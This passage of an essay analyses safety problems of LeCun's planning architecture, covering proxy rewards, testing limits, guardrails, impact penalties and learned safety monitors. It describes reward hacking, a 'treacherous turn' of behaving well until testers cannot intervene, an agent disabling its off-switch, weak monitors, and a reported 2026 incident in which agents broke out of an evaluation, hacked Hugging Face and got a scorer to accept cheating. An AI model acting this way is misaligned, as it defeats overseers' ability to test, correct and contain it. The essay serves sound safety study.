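This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the measure will fail. Some relationships hold far beyond the data that first supported them, and designers who understand why a measure works can often tell where it will fail.

### When the machine gains new options

Designers who can't list every action can watch what the machine does in tests, but tests don't cover options it gains later. In a *context change*, the machine does well during testing, then gains more options and does badly with the same cost function. Arbital's *Context disaster* illustrates this with another machine that tries to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can only make people smile by doing its job well. Once it controls robots, it can tickle people, and once it understands people better, it can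 give them heroin.

Formally, this is the same as an unforeseen optimum, except that the smaller set contains the options available during testing instead of those the designers thought of. In practice, it comes from trusting a track record rather than an argument. The hospital could test its robot for a month on a floor where it can't open doors, and see nothing worse than weaving. If the hospital then gave the robot a door pass, the robot would go through the sterile room, even though its rule and cost were the same as before.

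Pan and colleagues provide some early evidence on what happens as agents gain options. They trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, the response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, at least one for each setting, and compared each with the true reward as the agents became more capable.

One traffic experiment varied how precisely the agent could control the acceleration of its cars. The experiment rounded every acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so a smaller step gave the agent a finer choice. As the steps got smaller, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In terms of costs, the extra options made the result worse without lowering the stated cost by much. This can happen because, when two actions have the same stated cost, the agent has no reason to prefer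 the one that is better for people.

They ran this test in only one of the four settings, so it can't show how common the effect is. They saw more dramatic changes when they kept the action space the same and made the agents' neural networks larger, which widens the range of behaviour that training can find. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at some network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

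One of these agents controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. For example, if 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second while one merges at 15, the average is 24.5. If the merging car stops and the other 19 speed up to 27, the average rises to 25.65, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

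A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this. Checking whether the proxy was correlated with the true reward would not have helped much either. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were strongly correlated, even for agents that were exploiting the proxy.

Larger networks didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, they generally flew better and scored more points, so both the proxy and true rewards rose. Four of the nine proxies caused no drop in the true reward. The experiments were small simulations of trained agents, none of which planned with an explicit cost, but they show that good results with a less capable machine can be a poor guide to what a more capable one will do with the same proxy.

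### What a test can establish

The philosopher John Danaher presented an objection to worries about AI catastrophe based on testing. Engineers can, on this view, test a machine rigorously in a restricted environment before releasing it, and the tests should show that it is safe.

Arbital replies with a comparison to drawing balls from a barrel. A random sample from one barrel gives a statistical guarantee about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. A machine with new options is like a different barrel, so the guarantee does not cover it.

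Even for a single barrel, the guarantee can be weak. If designers try a million of the robot's plans at random and find none that are harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in a million are. That still allows for about 286 million harmful plans among the 95 trillion. The planner also chooses the lowest-cost plan rather than a random one, so whether that plan is harmful matters more than the proportion of plans that are. Testing the plans that the planner chooses would make more sense, but the hospital did this before it gave the robot a door pass, so its tests didn't cover plans that used the pass.

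Tests on a small action space can still be useful, but designers need some knowledge of how the new options relate to the old ones. According to Arbital, we can learn something about one barrel from draws from a similar one, and past measurements of an electron's mass are a good guide to its mass tomorrow.

Sometimes the designers can show that every new route takes more than 4 minutes, in which case the robot will keep weaving and their tests still apply. They may also be able to test the parts of a plan separately. If the harm of a plan is just the sum of the harms of its steps, a complete set of tests on single steps covers every plan the robot can build from them. This fails when steps interact. A robot that blocks one fire exit for a minute may do little harm, but two robots that block both exits could trap everyone inside.

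A machine may also be able to tell that people are testing it. Suppose it predicts that they will change its cost function if it behaves badly now, and that this would lead to a higher long-run cost by its current function. Its lowest-cost plan may then be to behave well until they can no longer intervene. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky compares judging such a machine by its behaviour to deciding whether to trust a stranger with ten billion dollars. The stranger could hand over five-dollar bills all day to prove his honesty, but a con man would do the same, so the bills are no evidence of it.

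Danaher worries that, if this argument is right, no amount of evidence could show that a machine is safe. Yudkowsky agrees that the short-term results of a strategic machine's actions cannot show this, but thinks people could learn more by monitoring its reasoning. LeCun's planner has an advantage here because people may be able to inspect the future it predicts before it acts. The argument applies only to a machine that can model its testers and whose cost function counts what happens after the test. A delivery robot that plans ten minutes ahead has no use for a treacherous turn, but it can still do things people did not expect when it gets a door pass.

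People can also be wrong about which actions a test environment allows. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went well beyond the evaluation they had been assigned. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, an AI company. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved, and that they put days of work into getting the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating. This is strong evidence that a test can offer many more actions than its designers intended, but much weaker evidence about the lowest-cost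 rule, because these agents were trained policies and did not explicitly minimise a cost. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs encouraged the behaviour.

### Search as an adversary

In LeCun's design, the machine may have to judge unfamiliar actions with a partly learned cost function. Byrnes argues that the machine's search for low-cost actions would then tend to exploit errors in that function.

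LeCun's paper suggests social terms for the intrinsic cost, such as finding human pain unpleasant, but doesn't explain how to compute them. Byrnes guesses at a method in which engineers record video from the robot as it moves about, then pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with people? Is it in their company? Are people nearby experiencing joy? Is someone praising the robot? Is someone in pain? The engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain lowering the score, and train a network to predict it from any frame. They then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

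This score could favour terrible plans even when the network makes no mistakes. Byrnes imagines people strapped into beds on a permanent heroin drip, who are always nearby, feel no pain and keep thanking the machine. He says it doesn't immediately follow that the machine would do this, but guesses that some failure of this kind would be pretty likely.

His argument about search concerns two possible sources of error. The frozen network may have to score scenes very unlike the frames people rated, and the critic may have to predict the future intrinsic cost of plans very unlike anything the machine has tried. To illustrate the first, he imagines a machine that enjoys films of happy people and starts to make its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds that certain textures give the film an extraordinarily good score. To illustrate the second, he imagines a machine that can invent new technology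 and so has access to plans unlike anything in history. If the critic wrongly gives one of them a very low cost, a search for low-cost plans is likely to find it.

A planner resembles an adversary in how it searches, although it isn't trying to fool the network. Researchers often find inputs that fool a network by calculating how small changes to the input would change its output, then changing the input to increase the error. LeCun's planner makes the same kind of calculation to find how small changes to a plan would lower its cost. A change can lower the cost by improving the predicted outcome or by exploiting a mistake in the network, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two.

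LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so the machine can't correct a learned term's mistakes from experience. However long it watched the strange film, it would not learn that no one in it is happy. Its makers could retrain the network between versions, but they would be fixing errors one by one, after the search had found them.

Byrnes's argument applies more strongly to machines that can do more. The frozen network only has to be right about the scenes the planner can bring about. For a robot that carries samples around one building, engineers might be able to cover most of those scenes. Byrnes is mainly concerned with machines that can do original research, where nobody can collect examples of the results in advance.

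### Leventov's changes to the design

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov proposes changes to LeCun's H-JEPA architecture that might deal with these problems. His main addition is an "Altruism Controller", a module that would record how much of a plan's cost usually comes from social terms and how much from terms such as power and resources, depending on the situation and the level of planning. Saving energy would normally matter most when the robot plans how to move its arm, but the happiness of the people around it should matter more when it plans its day.

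The controller would interrupt if it detected an unfamiliar situation or a day's plan that depended unusually heavily on gaining resources. The machine would then think again at a higher level or adjust the module that proposes plans. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the machine could tamper with it, but points out that other practical approaches to AI safety also lack a proof.

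Designers can build an alarm for unusual plans without knowing in advance what will go wrong. It would be good at catching a plan to charm people into handing over a power supply, because that plan visibly depends on resources. It would be worse at catching Byrnes's film, which the faulty network scores very highly for human happiness. The controller would register the plan's social motives as excellent, so only its check for unfamiliar situations could help.

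Pan and colleagues tested a similar kind of alarm, and the results are not encouraging. Each detector looked for problematic agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent whose results were acceptable. Its score was how often it would rate a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Across five tasks the scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector scored below 60 on at least one task. These were simple baselines, and better detectors may well exist by now.

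Rejecting plans and trying again also amounts to searching for a plan the alarm misses. Suppose the alarm misses one harmful plan in a hundred, and the machine keeps proposing different harmful plans until one gets through. If the misses are independent, this takes a hundred attempts on average, which isn't many for a planner. The controller would need to change what the machine is looking for, as Leventov intends, as well as reject harmful plans.

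Leventov suggests handling unfamiliar plans by adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows good reasoning in ethics, science, psychology and other fields. He says this would be much harder to do than to describe, because people disagree about many of these subjects and he isn't sure that a network could learn them from examples. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted, so disagreement isn't the main obstacle. This seems a fair objection to the incomplete proposal, but it doesn't show that the design is impossible.

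### Planning through a learned world model

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, measured a version of Byrnes's problem in which the errors are in the world model instead of the cost. They tested planners much like LeCun's, which find a sequence of actions to bring about a chosen goal.

The world model learned from recordings of existing behaviour, and it represents each state as an abstract summary of a camera image. The stated cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted final state and the goal.

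They compared two ways to search for the lowest cost. The gradient-based planner starts with a random sequence and repeatedly adjusts every action in the direction that lowers the predicted distance. The sampling planner tries many sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones similar to those. They then ran the chosen actions in a simulator to find the real distance from the goal, and calculated

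`gap = distance in the simulator − distance predicted by the world model`

A large positive gap means the plan looked much better than it was. In a simple maze, using 50 starting points and goals that the model hadn't seen, the gap grew as the gradient-based planner refined its plans, because the predicted distance fell while the real distance didn't improve. The sampling planner had almost no gap.

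Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations. The planner might reach states that the world model had not been trained on, where its predictions were poor. Or the calculated cost might be so uneven that small adjustments led the planner to low points that were not the lowest.

To test the first explanation, they ran the planner's plans in the simulator, added the results to the training data and retrained the model. To test the second, they used adversarial training. They made small changes to the recorded actions and states, chosen to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible, and trained the model to predict correctly anyway. This made the cost vary more smoothly from one plan to the next. The table shows how often the planners completed four of the tasks.

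| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer through a maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Get past a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Push a block into place | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Move an arm to a target | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

The second column is the most interesting for safety because it shows that a machine can keep making a mistake even after its designers have shown it what really happens. Training on the real results made no difference in two of the three tasks. In the maze, it raised the success rate but didn't reduce the gap. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, and it doesn't require a simulator.

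All the planners in the table replanned after every few actions, as LeCun's robot would. Replanning lets a machine recover from some errors, but the original gradient-based planner still failed in the maze about a third of the time.

A failure in these tasks meant that a simulated object didn't reach its goal, so the experiment measured competence, not harm. But the same kind of error could affect a guardrail. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that a corridor will be empty, the robot won't include the cost of hitting someone there when it chooses an action.

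The sampling planner's results count against the simplest version of Byrnes's argument. Both planners minimised the same predicted distance through a learned model, but only the gradient-based planner consistently ended up where the model was wrong. So how a machine searches matters, as well as how low it gets the cost. But designers can't always choose the safer method. The sampling planner took more than ten times as long, and it did worse than gradient-based planning over the longest time span in a task that involved planning a human body's movements, with 48 numbers to set at every step. The machines LeCun has in mind would have far more to control than a block or an arm.

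Adversarial training is a promising fix, and Agrawal and colleagues found that it also improved planning with a newer world model that LeCun co-developed. But it teaches the model about small changes to actions and states already in the data, and crossing a sterile room instead of walking down a corridor is a large change.

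## Adding penalties and constraints for safety

LeCun's answer to most of these problems is to give the machine guardrails. For the hospital robot, an obvious guardrail is a cost for passing close to people. Suppose the designers add 1 point to the stated cost for each person who comes within a metre of the robot. Weaving brings the robot that close to two people, and the other routes don't bring it that close to anyone.

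| Action | Minutes | Penalty | New stated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the corridor to clear | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Take the long way round | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Weave between people | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Cross the empty sterile room | 2 | 0 | 2 | 52 |

If the robot can choose only among the three actions its designers listed, the penalty makes it take the long way round, which also has the lowest true cost of the three. But if its search can reach the sterile room, it still goes there, because the room is empty and the penalty counts only people.

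### A price or a limit

Designers can build a guardrail as a price or as a limit. Let G(a) be the number of people who come within a metre of the robot under plan a. A penalty with weight w has the robot minimise C(a) + w × G(a), where C(a) is the time in minutes. A *hard constraint* removes every plan that breaks the rule, and the robot takes the fastest of the rest:

`minimise C(a), over all a in A with G(a) = 0`

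LeCun describes guardrails as both costs and constraints. In the slides for his 2026 lecture at Brown, he draws them as costs next to the task cost, but writes that they "implement safety constraints". In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), a transcript of his conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he says that the machine "can do nothing else" but accomplish its objective subject to the guardrails. This is true if the guardrails are constraints, but if they are penalties in a weighted sum, a large enough saving on the task can outweigh them.

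Suppose the corridor will stay full all day and a closed door lengthens the long way to 6.5 minutes. Weaving has a stated cost of 6, so the robot weaves. The true cost is 7, because the designers set the penalty at 1 point per person for harm they value at 1.5.

Raising the weight to 1.5 would fix this case. If the long way took an hour, the robot would weave even with the correct weight, and the designers would agree with that choice because their true cost also includes time. A large gain can therefore rightly outweigh a penalty, unless the weight is too low or the designers meant that no saving of time could justify the harm.

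Because the cost cannot fall below zero, a robot with a safe 5-minute route can save at most 5 minutes by taking another. A penalty of 6 points for each person passed too closely will therefore stop it from weaving, however fast weaving becomes. This protection is weaker when the harm is only a risk. If a route carries a 1 per cent chance of passing one person too closely, the average penalty is 0.06 points, and the robot will take that route to save four seconds.

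A hard constraint forbids an action no matter how much that action would reduce the cost, but it may leave the agent with no allowed action. If the robot must stay at least a metre from people and a patient walks up to it, every plan violates the constraint from the start, including standing still. What the robot does next depends on what its programmers specified for that case, and they may not have specified anything.

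Uncertainty makes a constraint more likely to rule out every plan. In a busy hospital, every route has some chance of bringing the robot too close to someone, so the designers have to permit some chance, say 1 per cent on each delivery. The robot will then accept a risk up to that limit whenever a riskier route is faster. Over 1,000 deliveries, it could come too close to someone on about ten of them without breaking the rule.

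Minimum distances raise the same problem. If the fastest allowed path passes people at exactly one metre, the robot will take it. If its sensor is as likely to read too high as too low, about half of those passes will actually be closer than a metre, so engineers usually add a margin.

Finally, a constraint protects only what it is set up to detect. Replacing the penalty with a hard constraint would not keep the robot out of the sterile room when the room is empty, because the robot would pass nobody there.

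### Blocking one plan at a time

The designers could also add a rule against entering the sterile room. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the participants disagreed about how well such additions can make an agent safe. Russell described a small artificial world in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person in this world might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that simple terms in the objective would prevent such behaviour, and that leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes. Richard Mallah objected that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly.

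Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect the list of caveats to keep growing. Suppose a machine ranks plan X highest, and the designers add a penalty that they think covers everything wrong with X. The next-best plan may then be the most similar one that avoids the penalty, because it probably shares whatever made X score well. The hospital robot crossed the sterile room because the room lies between the ward and the laboratory. If the designers block that room, the robot may cut through the scrub room next door, which surgeons also need to keep clean.

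Arbital's main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. It starts by telling jokes and helping with chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that the penalties don't cover. After the programmers penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and later to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it willingly. After they block that too, the AI goes back to chores and seems safe. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to resist further changes, and finds that it can alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

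In this story the programmers catch every plan before the AI carries it out, except the last. Arbital accepts that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with people and letting them edit its goals, but recommends against depending on this.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the machine searches for plans that meet some criterion, so a criterion that favours X can also favour similar plans. Second, the domain is rich, meaning that there are too many plans similar to X for designers to be sure they have described them all. Third, the designers have no exact test of what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because someone who forbids the centre square can check each of the other eight. Chess meets the second condition but not the third, because programmers can state exactly what counts as winning, so they don't need an endless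 list of bad positions.

The hospital robot meets the condition about search. Whether its domain is rich depends on what it can do. If a plan is a list of rooms to pass through, the designers can check every room in the building. If the robot can also open doors, call lifts, move trolleys and choose its timing, they probably can't check every combination of actions. They also have no exact test for a good delivery, or they would have used it as the cost.

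Arbital suggests that people underestimate the problem because a single word can stand for a category with a very complicated boundary. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has no simple chemical description. Likewise, an instruction to do X but not in a "weird" way seems simple to the person who gives it. Much as the theory predicts, businesses often respond to a ban on a profitable scheme by moving to a similar one that the law's wording just fails to cover.

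Arbital prefers listing what the machine may do to listing what it may not. The hospital could approve a set of corridors and let the robot plan only within them. This rules out the sterile room even if nobody thought about it. It also rules out the staff lift, which is quick and harmless, until someone approves it. Approval has to cover the circumstances as well as the place, because a corridor that is suitable in the afternoon may be full of sleeping patients at night.

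In a comment on the Arbital page, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of the argument but takes it as an argument against building machines that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. He thinks any design with this problem is likely to be unworkable for many other reasons, so he expects sensible researchers to build something else. He says a system that maximises X with an ad hoc penalty for some bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and he thinks people are unlikely to build one. The article's author replied that Christiano's alternatives would probably also end up taking a maximum over a rich set of options once somebody worked out the details.

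Christiano's response is a reasonable defence of AI research as a whole, but it doesn't help LeCun much, because his planner does minimise an explicit cost with guardrail terms added. LeCun would have to show that his guardrails are better than an ad hoc list. In the 2019 debate he suggested that part of the objective would be trainable, so that people could teach a machine to behave properly without reprogramming it. He also suggested that if machines became too clever for people to set their objectives, equally powerful machines could do it, rather like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. The discriminator learns to tell real data from the output of a second network, the generator. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio answered that such networks tend to be biased, and that optimising a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the generator ends up producing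 a single kind of output. A planner that searches against a frozen guardrail is in a similar position to that generator.

### The comparison with aircraft

LeCun expects AI to become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did, and doesn't claim that designers will get guardrails right the first time. He accepts that slight mistakes may hurt some people along the way. In 2019 he pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, quotes him comparing worries about superhuman AI to worries about turbojet safety in 1920.

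LeCun told Thompson in 2025 that designing guardrails is "not a solved problem", but not infeasible either. He said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. Aircraft have a safety record accumulated over decades, but nobody has yet built the machine LeCun describes, so his estimate can only be a forecast of how refinement will turn out.

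Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries, while AI has little regulation. LeCun replied that AI systems for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also need careful testing and government approval. He said chatbots don't need this because the risk of major harm from them is small. His reply is fair for medical devices, but a general-purpose planner might not fit any category that regulators already test.

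The comparison works well for faults such as metal fatigue. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Engineers put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until it cracked. This crack had the same cause as the ones in the air, so the engineers could find that cause on the ground and redesign the aircraft. The authorities grounded the Comets in the meantime, and the fault in the remaining aircraft did not change in response to inspection.

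After designers add a penalty or constraint, a lowest-cost planner searches again and picks whichever plan now has the lowest cost. Similarly, strengthening one part of a wing leaves another part as the weakest. But a wing has a limited number of parts, and engineers know what load it has to carry, whereas a robot with a new door pass has plans that its designers never tested.

Suppose 30 kinds of harmful plan score better than the long way round, and each repair blocks one kind. The designers will need 30 repairs, and if they learn of each kind only when the robot carries it out, there will also be 30 harmful deliveries. They could shorten the process by writing broader rules or inspecting plans in advance. For a delivery robot, the hospital might well tolerate the early mistakes, because it can switch the robot off and the damage from one delivery is limited.

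In 2019, Bengio worried that neither of these things would stay true. He argued that as machines and organisations become more powerful, they can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives, and each flaw does more damage and leaves less time to react. He guessed that LeCun would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes are existential.

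LeCun gave Facebook as an example of successful correction. After problems emerged, it stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the same facts supported his own view, because a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both points seem right. Facebook did correct the objective, but only after using it on a very large number of people.

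The latest test of this reply is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that such incidents are "totally preventable" and result from poor oversight and design. He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

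LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, and engineers can learn from the failure. But a sandbox is a hard constraint on what an agent can reach, and a leading AI company believed it had one. In 2019 he expected safeguards to work because only very foolish people would leave them out, but the Hugging Face attack shows that people can include a safeguard and still get it wrong.

### Penalising side effects in general

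Designers can penalise the machine for making unnecessary changes, so that they don't have to name each bad plan. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose adding a weighted penalty for the agent's overall effect on the world, which they measure by comparing the world in which people switch the AI on with the world in which they never do. One of their methods is to predict a huge number of ordinary quantities in both worlds, such as the air pressure in a distant city or the closing level of a stock exchange, and penalise the differences. A plan to take over the hospital would change many of these quantities, whatever the plan's purpose.

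A useful machine has to have some effect, so Armstrong and Levinstein also look for safe ways to allow one. In one example, an asteroid is approaching the Earth, and two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at it. Each AI assumes the other's answer will be wrong, so it expects its own answer to have very little effect, but the two answers together save the planet.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measures side effects by the options that the agent destroys. Let R(s, x) be a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent could get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the present state s with a *baseline* state b, which stands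 for how things would have been without the side effect:

`penalty = (1/N) × sum over all N states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))`

For simplicity, suppose R is 1 for any state the robot can reach and 0 otherwise. In half of the states it can reach from the baseline, the sterile room is still sterile. Crossing the room puts all of those states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. If the designers give this penalty a weight of 10, crossing the room costs 2 + 5 = 7 points, while the long way round still costs 5. The robot then avoids the room, although nobody wrote a rule about it.

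However, this works only if the world model represents whether the room is sterile. The penalty also shrinks if cleaners can quickly make the room sterile again, even if a patient is due in surgery before they finish. It doesn't discourage weaving either, because people who jump out of the way soon carry on walking, so no state becomes unreachable. Weaving still costs only 4, so the designers would need the penalty for passing close to people as well.

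The choice of baseline can also create problems. If the baseline is the state the agent started in, the agent is penalised for any lasting change, including changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a *gridworld*, a simulated room made of squares, in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take it off the belt before the person can eat it. A hospital robot might similarly try to stop a nurse from opening the last sterile dressing.

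Designers can instead compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This no longer penalises the agent for other people's choices, but the agent may undo its own good work, which is called *offsetting*. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

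Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to break it. In their gridworlds, an agent using relative reachability with this *stepwise* baseline neither interfered with the sushi nor broke the vase. But some offsetting is desirable. A robot that opens a ward door should close it again, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to, because doing nothing now leaves the door open.

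*Attainable utility preservation* uses the same stepwise comparison but penalises gains as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) describe it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and is penalised for any change in how well it could pursue them. Gaining control over a building would help with many goals, so the penalty directly discourages this. In one of the paper's gridworlds, the agent will soon be switched off unless it disables the switch. A penalty that counts only lost options gives it no reason to leave the switch alone, since staying on loses no options. Attainable utility preservation penalises disabling the switch because doing so would greatly increase what the agent could achieve later. In the experiment, the agent left the switch alone.

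Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also found that this method reduced side effects in SafeLife, a larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. The results are encouraging for such a simple penalty, but the agents were weak and the worlds small. A more capable agent might look for gaps in the measure. For example, it could build a second machine to gather power while its own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals stayed the same.

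An impact penalty also needs a weight, so a large enough gain can outweigh it, as with any other penalty. In the robot example, the robot again goes through the sterile room if the weight is below 6.

### What control theory can guarantee

Control engineers have methods that guarantee safety, provided that the model of the machine is right and they have correctly described what counts as failure.

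One of these methods is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent minimises one running total while keeping the average of another within a limit. If the hospital allows an average of one person per delivery to come within a metre, and the sterile room is locked, the fastest policy is to weave on half of the deliveries and go round on the other half, which cuts the average time from 5 minutes to 4.5. This meets the limit, but the robot still passes two people too closely each time it weaves.

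Engineers who need protection on every trip use *safe sets*. A safe set contains the states from which the machine can still avoid failure forever, which is stricter than not having failed yet. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards someone who is standing still, and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second. It needs v²/(2b) = 2 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b is its braking rate. If it is 1.5 metres away, it hasn't hit the person yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

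A *barrier function* h keeps the machine inside such a set. It is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. For the robot, h can be the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. At each step, a controller permits only actions for which

`h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)`

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 and the robot has 1 metre to spare, it has to keep at least 0.8 metres after the next step, then 0.64, and so on, so h never becomes negative. Braking as hard as possible leaves h unchanged, because the distance and the stopping distance fall together. The robot therefore always has an allowed action, which solves the problem of a constraint that forbids everything.

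The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the figures used to calculate it. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard, it needs 4 metres to stop. With 3 metres left it will hit the person, although the controller calculates that it has a metre to spare. A planner designed to minimise time will often drive the robot as close to the barrier as the rule allows, where even a small error in the model can make the guarantee fail. If failure is defined only as hitting someone, the method does not protect the sterile room.

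### Guardrails that learn what is safe

Writing h by hand works for a robot in a corridor, but it is much harder for an agent that reads web pages or descriptions of a scene. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a small language model to provide h from experience. They call the result ReGuard.

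The designers supply a *failure margin*, a number that is negative when the agent has failed, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The safety value of a state is the worst margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure from then on:

`V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of failure margin)`

Here z is the agent's internal representation of what it has observed so far. The safe set contains every z for which V(z) is zero or more. The guardrail has a monitor, which estimates whether a proposed action would move z out of the safe set, and a fallback policy, which takes over if it would. Otherwise the agent carries on with its task.

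One ReGuard experiment shows why the monitor has to look ahead. A shopping agent starts with seven items in its basket, worth $469.89, and can remove up to five of them to bring the total below $50 before it pays. An unguarded agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It still had two removals left, but it could no longer meet the limit because the two cheapest remaining items cost $50.99 together. It paid $118.98. ReGuard finished with a basket worth $40.94.

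ReGuard stayed within the budget from seven of eight starting baskets. The untrained model it is based on did so from five, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, did so from seven. Eight baskets are too few to give a good estimate of how much the training helped.

The driving experiment provides better evidence. A simulated car moves at a constant speed, and the guardrail reads a text description of the car's position and the obstacles before choosing how to steer. The table shows how often the car reached the goal safely with different guardrails steering.

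| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on long-term outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's scores for single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on eventual outcomes clearly worked better than training on another model's assessment of each action, though GPT-5 dates from 2025 and a newer model with more time to reason might do better. Still, the failure rate of nearly 19 per cent is far from the safety guarantee that motivates the method. That guarantee holds if V is exact, but ReGuard learns an estimate of V.

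The errors in that estimate are also worrying, because the monitor flagged only 56 per cent of the proposed actions that would have led to a failure the fallback policy couldn't prevent. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The agents that ReGuard protected were ordinary language models that were not searching for its mistakes. A planner that searched for the fastest plan ReGuard would accept might cause more failures.

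They also acknowledge that training requires a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes, and that each guardrail is built for one fixed definition of failure. For the hospital robot, someone would have to include the sterile room in that definition before training began.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many guardrails for language models only detect harmful requests and refuse them. This works for a request for bomb-making instructions, because refusing leaves the situation unchanged. But refusing doesn't help when harm will happen unless the agent acts, as when a car is heading for an obstacle and will hit it if the driver doesn't steer.

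Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a guardrail modelled on LlamaGuard, which classifies outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. The blocking guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it intervened, an option a real car doesn't have. The car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. Adding a fallback policy hardly helped, because the monitor had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash on the next step. By the time it flagged an action, it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard did better because its monitor and fallback were trained together, so it tended to intervene while the fallback could still help.

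The hospital robot can at least stand still, but that isn't always safe either. It might stop in a doorway as staff rush a patient through, or hold a blood sample until the sample is useless. If designers use stopping as the fallback, they have to check its consequences, as they would for any other action.

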